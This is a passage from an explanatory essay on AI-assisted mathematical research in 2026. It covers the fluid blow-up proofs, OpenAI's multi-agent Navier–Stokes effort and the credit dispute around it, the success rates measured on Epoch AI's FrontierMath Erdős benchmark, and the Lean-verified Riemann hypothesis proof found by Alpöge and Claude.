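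The steep ripple then becomes the background for a finer one. The growth rate is proportional to the square root of the temperature gradient, so a gradient 100 times as steep makes the next ripple grow ten times as fast. If every ripple needed the same amount of growth, the stages would last 1, 0.1, 0.01, … units of time, and infinitely many would finish by time 1.111…. The real stages are more complicated, but a suitable choice of wavelengths still fits them all into a finite time.

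Each ripple also sets the fluid in motion, which would disturb the next ripple. Alpöge and Buckmaster's construction therefore turns the pattern briefly, until the ripple's own swirling has died away and only its temperature gradient is left. The external force compensates for any imbalance. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's version for porous media, the force was smooth in space, but they had not proved that it was smooth in time. The newer proofs correct each layer more precisely than the one before, so the leftover forces add up to a smooth force.

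The porous media equation came first. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe the division of work in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM blow-up to uniformly space-time smooth forcing*. Claude identified the main elements of the older proof and reproduced its argument. The three mathematicians had the ideas for adapting it and left much of the bookkeeping to Claude and OpenAI's Codex, such as tracking constants and the order in which estimates depend on one another. Claude's original version was overly complicated and stayed close to the structure of the older proof. The mathematicians simplified it with their own ideas, some of which came by analogy with another technique for fluid equations.

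Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of the year. He and Alpöge worked through the literature and improved preliminary results, but they got no further than porous media. In August they gave Claude ideas from that work and from other papers, and tried different forms for the layers. On August 15 this led to singularities for the Boussinesq and Euler equations, and a week later they had verified the result in Lean.

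Buckmaster and his collaborators called Claude's first Boussinesq paper "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics". They knew from August 22 that the theorem was true, and spent the following weeks trying to understand why. They tried other structures with Claude and Codex, found several different proofs, and ended up with one simpler than the proof they had checked. They hadn't finished this work when they published. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he considered AI slop, and said outside events had forced them to release it early.

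This project's failures are less well documented than those of the Grothendieck project, but its progress was clearly cumulative. The porous media proof supplied ideas for Boussinesq, and the two mathematicians were already trying to extend the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity. They also maintained the research state by reading each draft and deciding what to keep, so the project didn't depend on a summary that a model had rewritten 200 times.

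### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the company's effort to Tuesday, September 1. OpenAI had been training a new model for a few days when its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They decided to try the model on all the Millennium problems still open and on a few other important problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups, let them send messages only within their group, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B, and others C or D. OpenAI also set some easier problems, including one on the Euler equations without an external force. Nearly 100 agents worked on that one for about 50 hours and found a singularity.

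The Euler solution surprised OpenAI's researchers and convinced them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the solution. They also encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later, they had Codex extract the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. Dan Roberts, an OpenAI researcher quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), compares this to a bumblebee cross-pollinating the groups. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. By then it had about 10,000 agents, running on a version of the model trained further than the one OpenAI started with.

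The agents had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. That averages about 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculates that, at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the tokens would cost $15 million for all the problems together and $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI has not published what its internal model costs to run, so these estimates are rough.

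In OpenAI's account, people made the largest decisions. They chose the problems, assigned the versions, moved the agents after the Euler result, and decided when to share insights between groups. OpenAI doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided a proof, what they recorded, or how they decided that an approach had failed. The 10,000 agents may have stayed coherent for 88 hours without much help, or most of them may have repeated one another's work while a few made progress. Anthropic's logs of the zeta project make it possible to sort the subagents by what they contributed, but OpenAI's account has no comparable breakdown.

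OpenAI reports no result on the other Millennium problems. Everything other than Navier–Stokes took about 170 billion tokens, more than half of the total, and the only solution it reports from that work is the one for Euler. This isn't a fair measure of how hard the other problems were for the model, because OpenAI withdrew agents from them before the effort ended. But anyone who wants to know how often such an effort succeeds has to count those problems too. (OpenAI's October manuscripts, which the next section covers, allow a better estimate.)

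### A vortex that shrinks

The agents' proof describes a vortex in which fluid spirals inward and then flows out along the axis in both directions. The fluid spins faster as it nears the axis, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. As the singularity approaches, the core becomes smaller, thinner and faster. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core's radius and height each shrink to roughly a tenth and its speed grows roughly tenfold. Its volume falls to about a thousandth while its energy per unit volume rises about 100-fold, so its total energy falls to about a tenth. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

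(The exact powers differ slightly from these. The height shrinks a little more slowly than the radius, so the core gets more and more elongated, and the speed grows a little faster than the simple rule suggests.)

Most of the difficulty lies in the ring around the core, where the vortex has to join a calmer flow outside. With the vortex alone, the force needed in this ring would become infinite. The proof therefore adds small pulses to the ring. An extremely weak external force starts the pulses, and the vortex then amplifies them. They carry momentum from place to place, and the proof arranges them so that this transport cancels the infinite part of the force. Further corrections remove what is left of it.

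Both groups' proofs use small oscillations that a larger flow amplifies, but they use them for different purposes, which matters for the dispute that followed. In Alpöge and Buckmaster's construction, the ripples create the singularity, because each becomes the background for the next. In OpenAI's, the vortex creates the singularity and the pulses keep the force smooth.

### Did the 88 hours start from nothing?

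OpenAI confirms that the rumour of September 1 concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, since the two had only solved the Euler equations with a force. Buckmaster published their results on September 7 with a statement about his contacts with OpenAI, and Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later.

Buckmaster had asked OpenAI when it sent its first prompt. In a passage that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says the company eventually agreed that it did so after information about his work had reached it. Because he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, he also asked whether the model had access to their Codex sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. When he asked about training again, he says, he got no answer.

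OpenAI has since responded publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

Buckmaster was also suspicious because OpenAI's proof uses a force. He says that hardly anyone else was working on that approach and that a model would not arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement. He adds that he isn't accusing anyone and had not seen the proof. But the official problem includes two statements with a force, C and D, and OpenAI says it tried all four statements, which is enough to explain why some agents worked with a force. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the forcing approach that the AI used.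 They had published their method, so agents could have learned of it without seeing any private draft.

The proofs are the best evidence against direct copying. Their constructions differ, the pair had no Navier–Stokes proof to copy, and OpenAI's agents solved Euler without a force, while the pair had solved it with one. The idea of a background flow that amplifies small oscillations is older than either project. But these differences don't rule out a subtler influence, since training on the drafts could have made the model better at this kind of problem. The agents' messages might show where their ideas came from, but not what the model had learned in training. Repeating the run with a model trained without data from the pair's sessions would be a better test, but it would be very expensive.

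Even if no draft had any influence, the 88 hours leave out the model's training and the decades of published work it could draw on. They also leave out the rumour, which gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars that week. Knowing that a solution exists can also help with the mathematics. AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets once it was told in its prompt that they were possible. OpenAI doesn't say whether it mentioned the rumour in its prompts.

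It is also unclear how much the rumour affected the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI attributes the decision to the Euler result, but it also writes that by September 6 the rumour had led it to believe that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes. It doesn't say when the rumour became that specific. If this was before the agents changed problems, the mistaken rumour may have contributed to the decision.

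### What parallel work can replace

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work. The true figure is lower because the group grew during the run. The Euler result took much less work. One hundred agents ran for 50 hours, which is 5,000 agent-hours, or about seven months for a single agent running nonstop. This is surprisingly close to the time Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent, but the similarity doesn't establish a general rate for trading time against agents.

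The difference in speed between the two projects can't be credited to parallel work alone, because the groups used such different models. Alpöge and Buckmaster worked with Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and used GPT-6 Astra only to write up and check their arguments. OpenAI describes its internal model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A single copy of the internal model might have shortened Alpöge and Buckmaster's project a great deal. Their project also sped up sharply in its last weeks, but it isn't clear from the published history whether better models or the earlier groundwork was the reason. To separate the effect of parallel work from that of the model, OpenAI would have to give the same problem to 100 agents and to 10,000, with the same model and prompts.

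The order of events in the fast run shows one limit on parallel work. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes started from the Euler solution, which had taken about 50 hours. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, at most 38 hours remained for the rest of the work. More agents could have shortened each stage by trying more ideas at once, but they couldn't have used the Euler solution before it existed. Some groups might have found the proof without the Euler solution or the shared insights, but nobody has tested this.

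Parallel work also suited this problem because a group could try a wrong approach without harming the others' work, and a proof, once found, could be checked in Lean. Alpöge and Buckmaster's slow project could try only a few approaches at a time, and they had to commit to one method for most of a year. Their choice of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method was good, but they had to make it without knowing whether it would work. OpenAI could be less selective, and it made its main choice after the Euler result, when it had much better evidence about where to look.

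Understanding the proofs is harder to speed up in this way. Lean confirmed Alpöge and Buckmaster's August theorem within a week, but the two were still rewriting it when they published. OpenAI's proof runs to more than 160 pages, which other mathematicians have to read in order. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, calls solving such problems only a proxy for the real goal of mathematical understanding. He had learned the main ideas of the slow project from Buckmaster in a half-hour phone call.

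## September and October 2026: success rates across many open problems

The results on Fermat, the zeta function and Navier–Stokes became famous because the runs succeeded, so they don't show how often similar runs fail. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 1, 2026) presents new results that an early version of GPT-6 Astra obtained on ten open problems. It estimates that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, or $200 per problem. But Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without getting a solution.

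Terence Tao made the same complaint more generally in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes him as saying that most such evidence has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose what they spent. Without the prompts, nobody can tell how much mathematicians guided the system. It is also often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

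### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built the FrontierMath Erdős test to avoid most of these issues. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website. He wanted questions whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal, and he set no upper limit on difficulty.

Each system had one attempt at each conjecture, without human help and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It worked offline with Lean, mathematical software and the text of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The harness let the model start subagents, keep a to-do list and store notes in persistent memory. To succeed, the system had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program then checked that the proof matched the given statement exactly and added no assumptions.

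GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems, but the difference between it and the other models was probably not luck. Epoch AI later gave it more attempts at the same two problems. Counting the original attempts, all ten succeeded, each for less than $300. The other four models each attempted both problems once, and all eight attempts failed.

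GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts used up their $300 without producing a proof that passed the check. *FrontierMath Erdős* doesn't describe what the agents tried, so it's unclear whether any came close or repeated one bad idea for hours. The strict standard also gives no credit for partial results, or for correct arguments that the model can't formalize, for example because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem they rely on.

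A fixed budget makes comparisons between models fair but rules out long projects. Judging by the successful runs, $300 paid for about 20 hours of GPT-6 Astra's work. The Grothendieck project cost about $5,400 for 240 sessions, so at its average rate $300 would have covered about 13 of them. The project would have stopped during the failed search for an upper bound, long before the lower bound appeared in session 57.

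### What more money bought

OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated its costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 continued to about $550. GPT-6 Astra solved one more problem after passing the $300 limit, at a cost of $405. The official score excludes that solution.

The same run thus gives a score for several budgets. With a limit of $200 GPT-6 Astra would have solved nothing, since its two official successes cost $218 and $247. With $300 it solved two problems, and with about $550 it solved three. (The model also saw the wrong prices while it worked, and it might have paced itself differently if it had known the real ones.)

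The $405 problem, which Erdős posed in 1931, is number 1 on Bloom's list. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which different selections always have different totals. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best previous construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

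Epoch AI then made many more attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and each of two other problems in one of three attempts. That raised the total solved from 2 to 5 of the 68 problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved problems, between two and five on each, and none succeeded. If each attempt had had a 2% chance of success, the probability of 172 failures would have been only about 3%. Another attempt of the same kind is therefore unlikely to help much on most of these problems.

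The effect of a longer attempt is harder to judge. The two successful attempts at problem 1 took 27 and 84 hours, for what seems to be essentially the same argument. The cost of solving problem 74, one of the two official successes, ranged from $47 to $271. With this much variation, a few attempts per problem aren't enough to distinguish the effect of a longer run from chance. The set-up also varied between attempts, and Epoch AI warns against treating them as a benchmark result.

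The harness may not have made good use of the extra time either. In an earlier test on OEIS conjectures, neither the version with subagents and memory nor the collection of papers changed accuracy relative to a basic agent with minimal tools.

### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, generated by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes result. The company said that a single agent had produced most of the results in response to a single prompt (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

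Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 results are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

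None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes the post's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the files don't state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, proves Lech's conjecture in algebra, open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the files covered the main theorems.

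### Why the rates can't be compared

The table sets these results beside the two earlier runs on Erdős problems.

| Run | Problems tried | Successes | Rate | Which problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 | 13 correct answers, 4 of them new | 1.9%, or 0.6% for new results | All those marked open on Bloom's website |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 Lean proofs | 2.5% | All those volunteers had stated in Lean |
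| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 Lean proofs | 2.9% | Bloom's choice of hard and interesting ones |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | About 4,000 | 372 solutions or advances | 9.3% | OpenAI's choice, from most areas of mathematics |
| The same, full solutions only | About 4,000 | About 234 | 5.9% | As above |

AlphaProof Nexus and GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal success rates, but their problems differed greatly in difficulty. Many of the problems available to AlphaProof Nexus were obscure, and Bloom left such problems out of his 68. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* adds that most Erdős problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other fields. The October problems spanned a much wider range of fields, so it isn't clear which list was harder on average.

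The standards of success differ too. OpenAI's count of 372 includes special cases, which would have scored zero in Epoch AI's test. A total can also shrink when it is later counted more strictly. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that AlphaProof Nexus's nine proofs concern only seven numbered problems, four of which were unambiguously resolved.

The October model was also stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and its costs are uncertain. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost rises to between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. Epoch AI estimates about $10,000 per solved problem for GPT-6 Astra, which solved 3% of the problems at $300 per attempt. These figures are far above the $200 per problem given in the August announcement, mainly because they include the failures.

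The wording of a prompt can affect how well a model does. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts who solved an Erdős problem with GPT-5.2 Pro, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they said the answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was.

### One prompt or a long project

In September OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. A month later, most of its results each came from one agent and one prompt. This suggests that a strong enough model can solve many open problems without a long project, including some that people had worked on for decades. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for counterexamples.

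The best example, from Epoch AI's extra attempts, is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. The conjecture is that any network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every k-point tree, where a tree is a connected network without loops, as in Jamison's conjecture. For k = 4, this means more than n links. Exactly n links are not enough, because a network of separate triangles has n links but no connected piece with four points.

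GPT-6 Astra's proof arranges the n points in every possible order and counts the links between the first point and the later ones. If the network has m links, the counts for all the orders add up to

2m × (n − 1)!

By induction, if some tree with k points is missing, this total is at most (k − 2) × n!. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, which is the conjecture. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over 64 years, but the full proof is short. The successful attempt took 20 hours and cost $363, and two other attempts failed.

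The same example also supports a more cautious view, because a sweep of short runs will tend to solve problems that need only one good idea. The three-hour average covers only the results OpenAI published. The model produced no reportable results on about 3,600 other problems, and nobody knows how many of them would need a long project.

Many of the good ideas were probably known methods that nobody had tried on a particular problem. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative. A model that can try thousands of such tricks on 4,000 problems has a good chance of finding matches that people have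 missed.

"One prompt" also describes only how much people contributed, so the agent may still have carried out a small project in response. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objects that OpenAI didn't disclose its procedure, so it was unclear whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At the upper end, the work would not fit in a context window of about a million tokens, and the agent would have needed some way to carry it forward.

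Some of the results also build on one another. One paper solves Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other papers from the release. The three withdrawn papers were linked in the same way, so one sign error undermined all three. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the model received its earlier results in later prompts or produced several papers in one run. If it received earlier results, the sweep was partly cumulative, even though each run was short.

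OpenAI says that one of its most important results did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of computation. In that result, the model proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously been able to exclude only a thin, narrowing sliver. The November proof of the full Riemann hypothesis was even further from being the product of a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts the October results with the repeated, expert-guided work behind that proof.

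The two views are compatible. Short runs can now solve a substantial minority of open problems, and it is hard to predict which ones, since the Erdős–Sós conjecture had looked like it would need a long project. But a short run's failure is weak evidence of what a long project would achieve. One could test this by taking problems that GPT-6 Astra has failed to solve and spending, say, $6,000 on each in two ways: on 20 separate attempts, and on one project that keeps its results and failures. Epoch AI's extra attempts come closest to the first half, and nobody has published the second.

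The test would also need a broader definition of success. Epoch AI accepts only a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. An agent would score zero for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians might regard that as a definitive result about the conjecture. In the Grothendieck project, a search for an upper bound produced a lower bound instead. That would have counted as a failure under Epoch AI's rules if the upper bound had been the target.

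## October and November 2026: six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The work took just under six weeks and began with an idea from the manuscripts OpenAI published on October 6. An expert directed the work this time, unlike in August, when Jarred Sumner kept Claude going. Alpöge is a number theorist and had been preparing for this problem since he was a student.

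### How far the primes can stray

The hypothesis places the zeros in the critical strip on its middle line, which limits how far the number of primes up to x can be from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The difference of 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. A zero four fifths of the way across the strip would eventually make the error grow roughly like x^0.8, which is about 63,000 when x is a million.

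Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similarly precise estimates of how many primes occur in evenly spaced sequences, such as the numbers that end in 7.

OpenAI's October theorem about the outer eighth of the strip is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists OpenAI's manuscript in its references with the date September 30. The theorem implies that the error grows no faster than about x^(7/8). Mathematicians had never proved a bound with an exponent smaller than 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia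 Institute of Technology calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", some of which were techniques that he and Radziwiłł had pioneered.

Alpöge started from a less prominent argument in the same release. The theorem it proved was strictly weaker than another result there, but he recognised its method as a version of one that had already been used to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis, though this version lacked one essential ingredient. He would not have found the argument there if OpenAI had published only its strongest results.

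### Stepanov's method

The counterpart concerns equations over finite number systems. For example, the equation y² = x³ + 1 has 11 solutions when numbers are replaced by their remainders on division by 7. The expected count is about 7, and the theorem limits the difference to 2√7, or about 5.3. André Weil proved this kind of bound in the 1940s, and Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof in 1969.

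Stepanov bounds the number of solutions by constructing an auxiliary function, a polynomial that vanishes at every solution without being zero everywhere. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so one of degree 1,000 allows at most 1,000 solutions. If it vanishes ten times at each solution, as (x − 3)¹⁰ does at 3, each solution counts as ten zeros and there can be at most 100 solutions.

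Vanishing more often requires a higher degree. Ignoring constants, a polynomial that vanishes m times at each of N solutions modulo p needs a degree of about mp + m² + p. Dividing by m gives

N ≤ p + m + p/m.

For a prime near 10,000, the error m + p/m is about 10,000 if m is 1, about 200 if m is 100, and about 1,010 if m is 1,000. The error is smallest when m is the square root of p, and it is then a small multiple of that square root.

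For whole numbers, divisibility by a prime takes the place of vanishing at a point. A positive whole number divisible by 2³, 3² and 5 is at least 360, so an upper limit on a number's size also limits which primes can divide it, and how often. But multiplicity is hard to imitate, because a polynomial vanishes twice at a point if both it and its derivative are zero there, and whole numbers have no useful derivative. If a derivative D obeys the usual rules for sums and products, then D(1) = D(1 × 1) = D(1) + D(1), so D(1) is 0. Every positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so D is 0 for all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's remark that one would need "something like differentiating whole numbers".

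### From October 6 to November 16

Alpöge's announcement includes a timeline that Claude compiled by searching their records. He warns that where Claude was the expert, he is partly paraphrasing its summary, which might make no sense. The timeline, written by the two participants just after they finished, is therefore a rough guide to the order of the ideas.

It begins with the determinant in OpenAI's argument. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table. For the rows (3, 1) and (10, 8), it is 3 × 8 − 1 × 10 = 14. The two rows leave the same remainders on division by 7, so the determinant is a multiple of 7 even though none of the entries is. A determinant can therefore be divisible by a prime because of the table's structure. In OpenAI's argument, this divisibility had the effect of vanishing once, but Alpöge wanted the determinant to vanish many times.

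On October 9 he and Claude found a setting where differentiation does make sense. Certain elliptic curves have functions that can be differentiated repeatedly. For about half of all primes p, the suitably scaled value after n differentiations is divisible by p roughly n/p times. If 7 is one of those primes, the value after 1,000 differentiations would be divisible by 7 roughly 140 times. The size of this value limits a sum over all of these primes at once.

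The October 19 entry concerns a new proof of Weil's theorem and of Pierre Deligne's extension of it. The proof compares the signs of two quantities. This seems to be the "toy setting" in which Alpöge says he saw two quite different ideas that he wanted to combine.

The next day they settled on a different target. Some of the earlier work had used the Möbius function, which is 1 or −1 depending on whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors, and 0 if a factor repeats. They now switched to Λ(n), which is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The quantity they wanted to limit was

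G(X) = Σ Λ(n)(X/n − 1) − X log X + (1 + γ)X,

where the sum covers all n up to X and γ is about 0.577. For X = 10, the sum is 9.114 and G is 1.861. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, shows how little room the hypothesis leaves. If it is true, G(X) stays within about 0.046√X of log 2π, which is 1.838. At X = 10 the margin is 0.146 and the actual difference is 0.023. If there were a zero off the line, G would eventually exceed any multiple of √X. It is therefore enough to prove an upper limit that grows only slightly faster than √X.

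This was a smaller change than the one in the Grothendieck project, because Alpöge and Claude were still trying to prove the same theorem and changed only the quantity they planned to use in the proof.

They then obtained multiplicity two from a determinant built out of automorphic forms, which generalize the modular forms in Wiles's proof. A theta lift is a standard way to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another. Using more lifts increased the multiplicity, and Alpöge writes that he knew from this point that they would succeed. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that for the rest, the two drew on ingredients "from Iwasawa theory to relative trace formulas". The timeline ends on November 16 with the generalized hypothesis.

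### A chain of √X lifts

Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion of a chain of about √X theta lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. Each lift imitates one unit of multiplicity. For primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, makes it possible to see what the chain does. The proof estimates the logarithm of one large determinant from above and from below. If we treat two nearly equal dimensions as equal, the two estimates combine into

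A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I.

Here A is the main term, L and I are errors, m is the number of lifts, and R is essentially a multiple of the amount by which a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value. The main terms cancel, which leaves

R ≤ (4L + 2I)/m.

Each lift makes each prime count one more time, as each extra order of vanishing does in Stepanov's method. Most of the work is keeping the errors small enough that dividing them by √X gives the bound required for the hypothesis.

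Alpöge asks of the length √X, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's multiplicity is the square root of p, which suggests √X by analogy. The zeros on the line also make the prime sum fluctuate by about √X, so even a longer chain could not bring the error below that. The suggestion is easy to justify in hindsight, but someone still had to take seriously a construction with a thousand or a million consecutive lifts when a single lift is already complicated.

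### Who contributed what

In his announcement, Alpöge takes credit for the direction, saying that he had the two of them trying to combine the ideas from the toy setting and guided them to the right analogous situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He mentions tens of occasions when Claude left him in awe but describes only the chain. Maier reads him as crediting Claude with the whole idea of imitating multiplicity by theta lifts. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts" and credits Claude only with the length of the chain.

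He also admits that he has little mastery of automorphic forms on larger groups, which the second half of the project depended on, and that he may have made odd choices in the argument.

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published the conversations, the approaches that failed, the amount of computation, the number of agents, or the way in which Claude kept records from one session to the next. Alpöge had written a longer, stream-of-consciousness account of how they found the pieces "through incredible confusion", but left it out on a mathematician's advice. That account might have been more useful here than the timeline. (Alpöge works for the company whose model he praises, and the announcement came a day after its stock-market debut. He calls the cynical explanation of the timing false.)

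The order of the ideas still shows that the work was cumulative. The determinant from October 6 and the repeated derivatives from October 9 both have counterparts in Liu's version of the proof, so losing the early results would have changed the outcome. It's less clear who preserved them. Claude could compile a timeline, so it had records to search, but Alpöge may have kept the main line of the project in his head, as Wiles did. In that case, the project provides little evidence about whether agents can maintain a research state for six weeks.

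### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge also had Claude write a version in ordinary prose, but decided not to publish it. It was more than 250,000 pages long, and he found that Theorem 1 began by explaining that a number other than ½ is either larger or smaller than ½.

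The Lean community could confirm the theorem without reading any of this, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the files. Several proof checkers accepted the result, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

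Volunteers then tried to shorten the proof. The technology writer Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that automatically deleting everything the final theorem didn't use would have shortened it by only about 8%, and that this smaller version never compiled. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems. The counts in the table come from Jay and from Dehaye (2026), *News from the front lines of AI disruption*.

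| Version | Lines in total | Lines of code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | 17,507,967 | |
| After trimming by volunteers, November 26 | 13,737,791 | |
| Sernau's readable edition, November 25 | 477,927 | about 300,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition, November 25 | about 113,000 | about 76,000 |

The original has 17 million lines, about 155 times as many as the compact edition. The ratio is more than 220 if only the compact edition's 76,000 lines of code are counted. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server, while an ordinary machine can build the compact edition in one or two hours.

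The original was long mainly because it used far more than it needed. If the agents had only left failed attempts in the files, deleting unused code would have removed most of the length. AlphaProof Nexus's proof of an Erdős problem had the same fault on a tiny scale, using a condition it didn't need. Jay reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original and that the rest builds the tools for it. Even 6.6% would be more than a million lines, about ten times the length of the whole compact edition.

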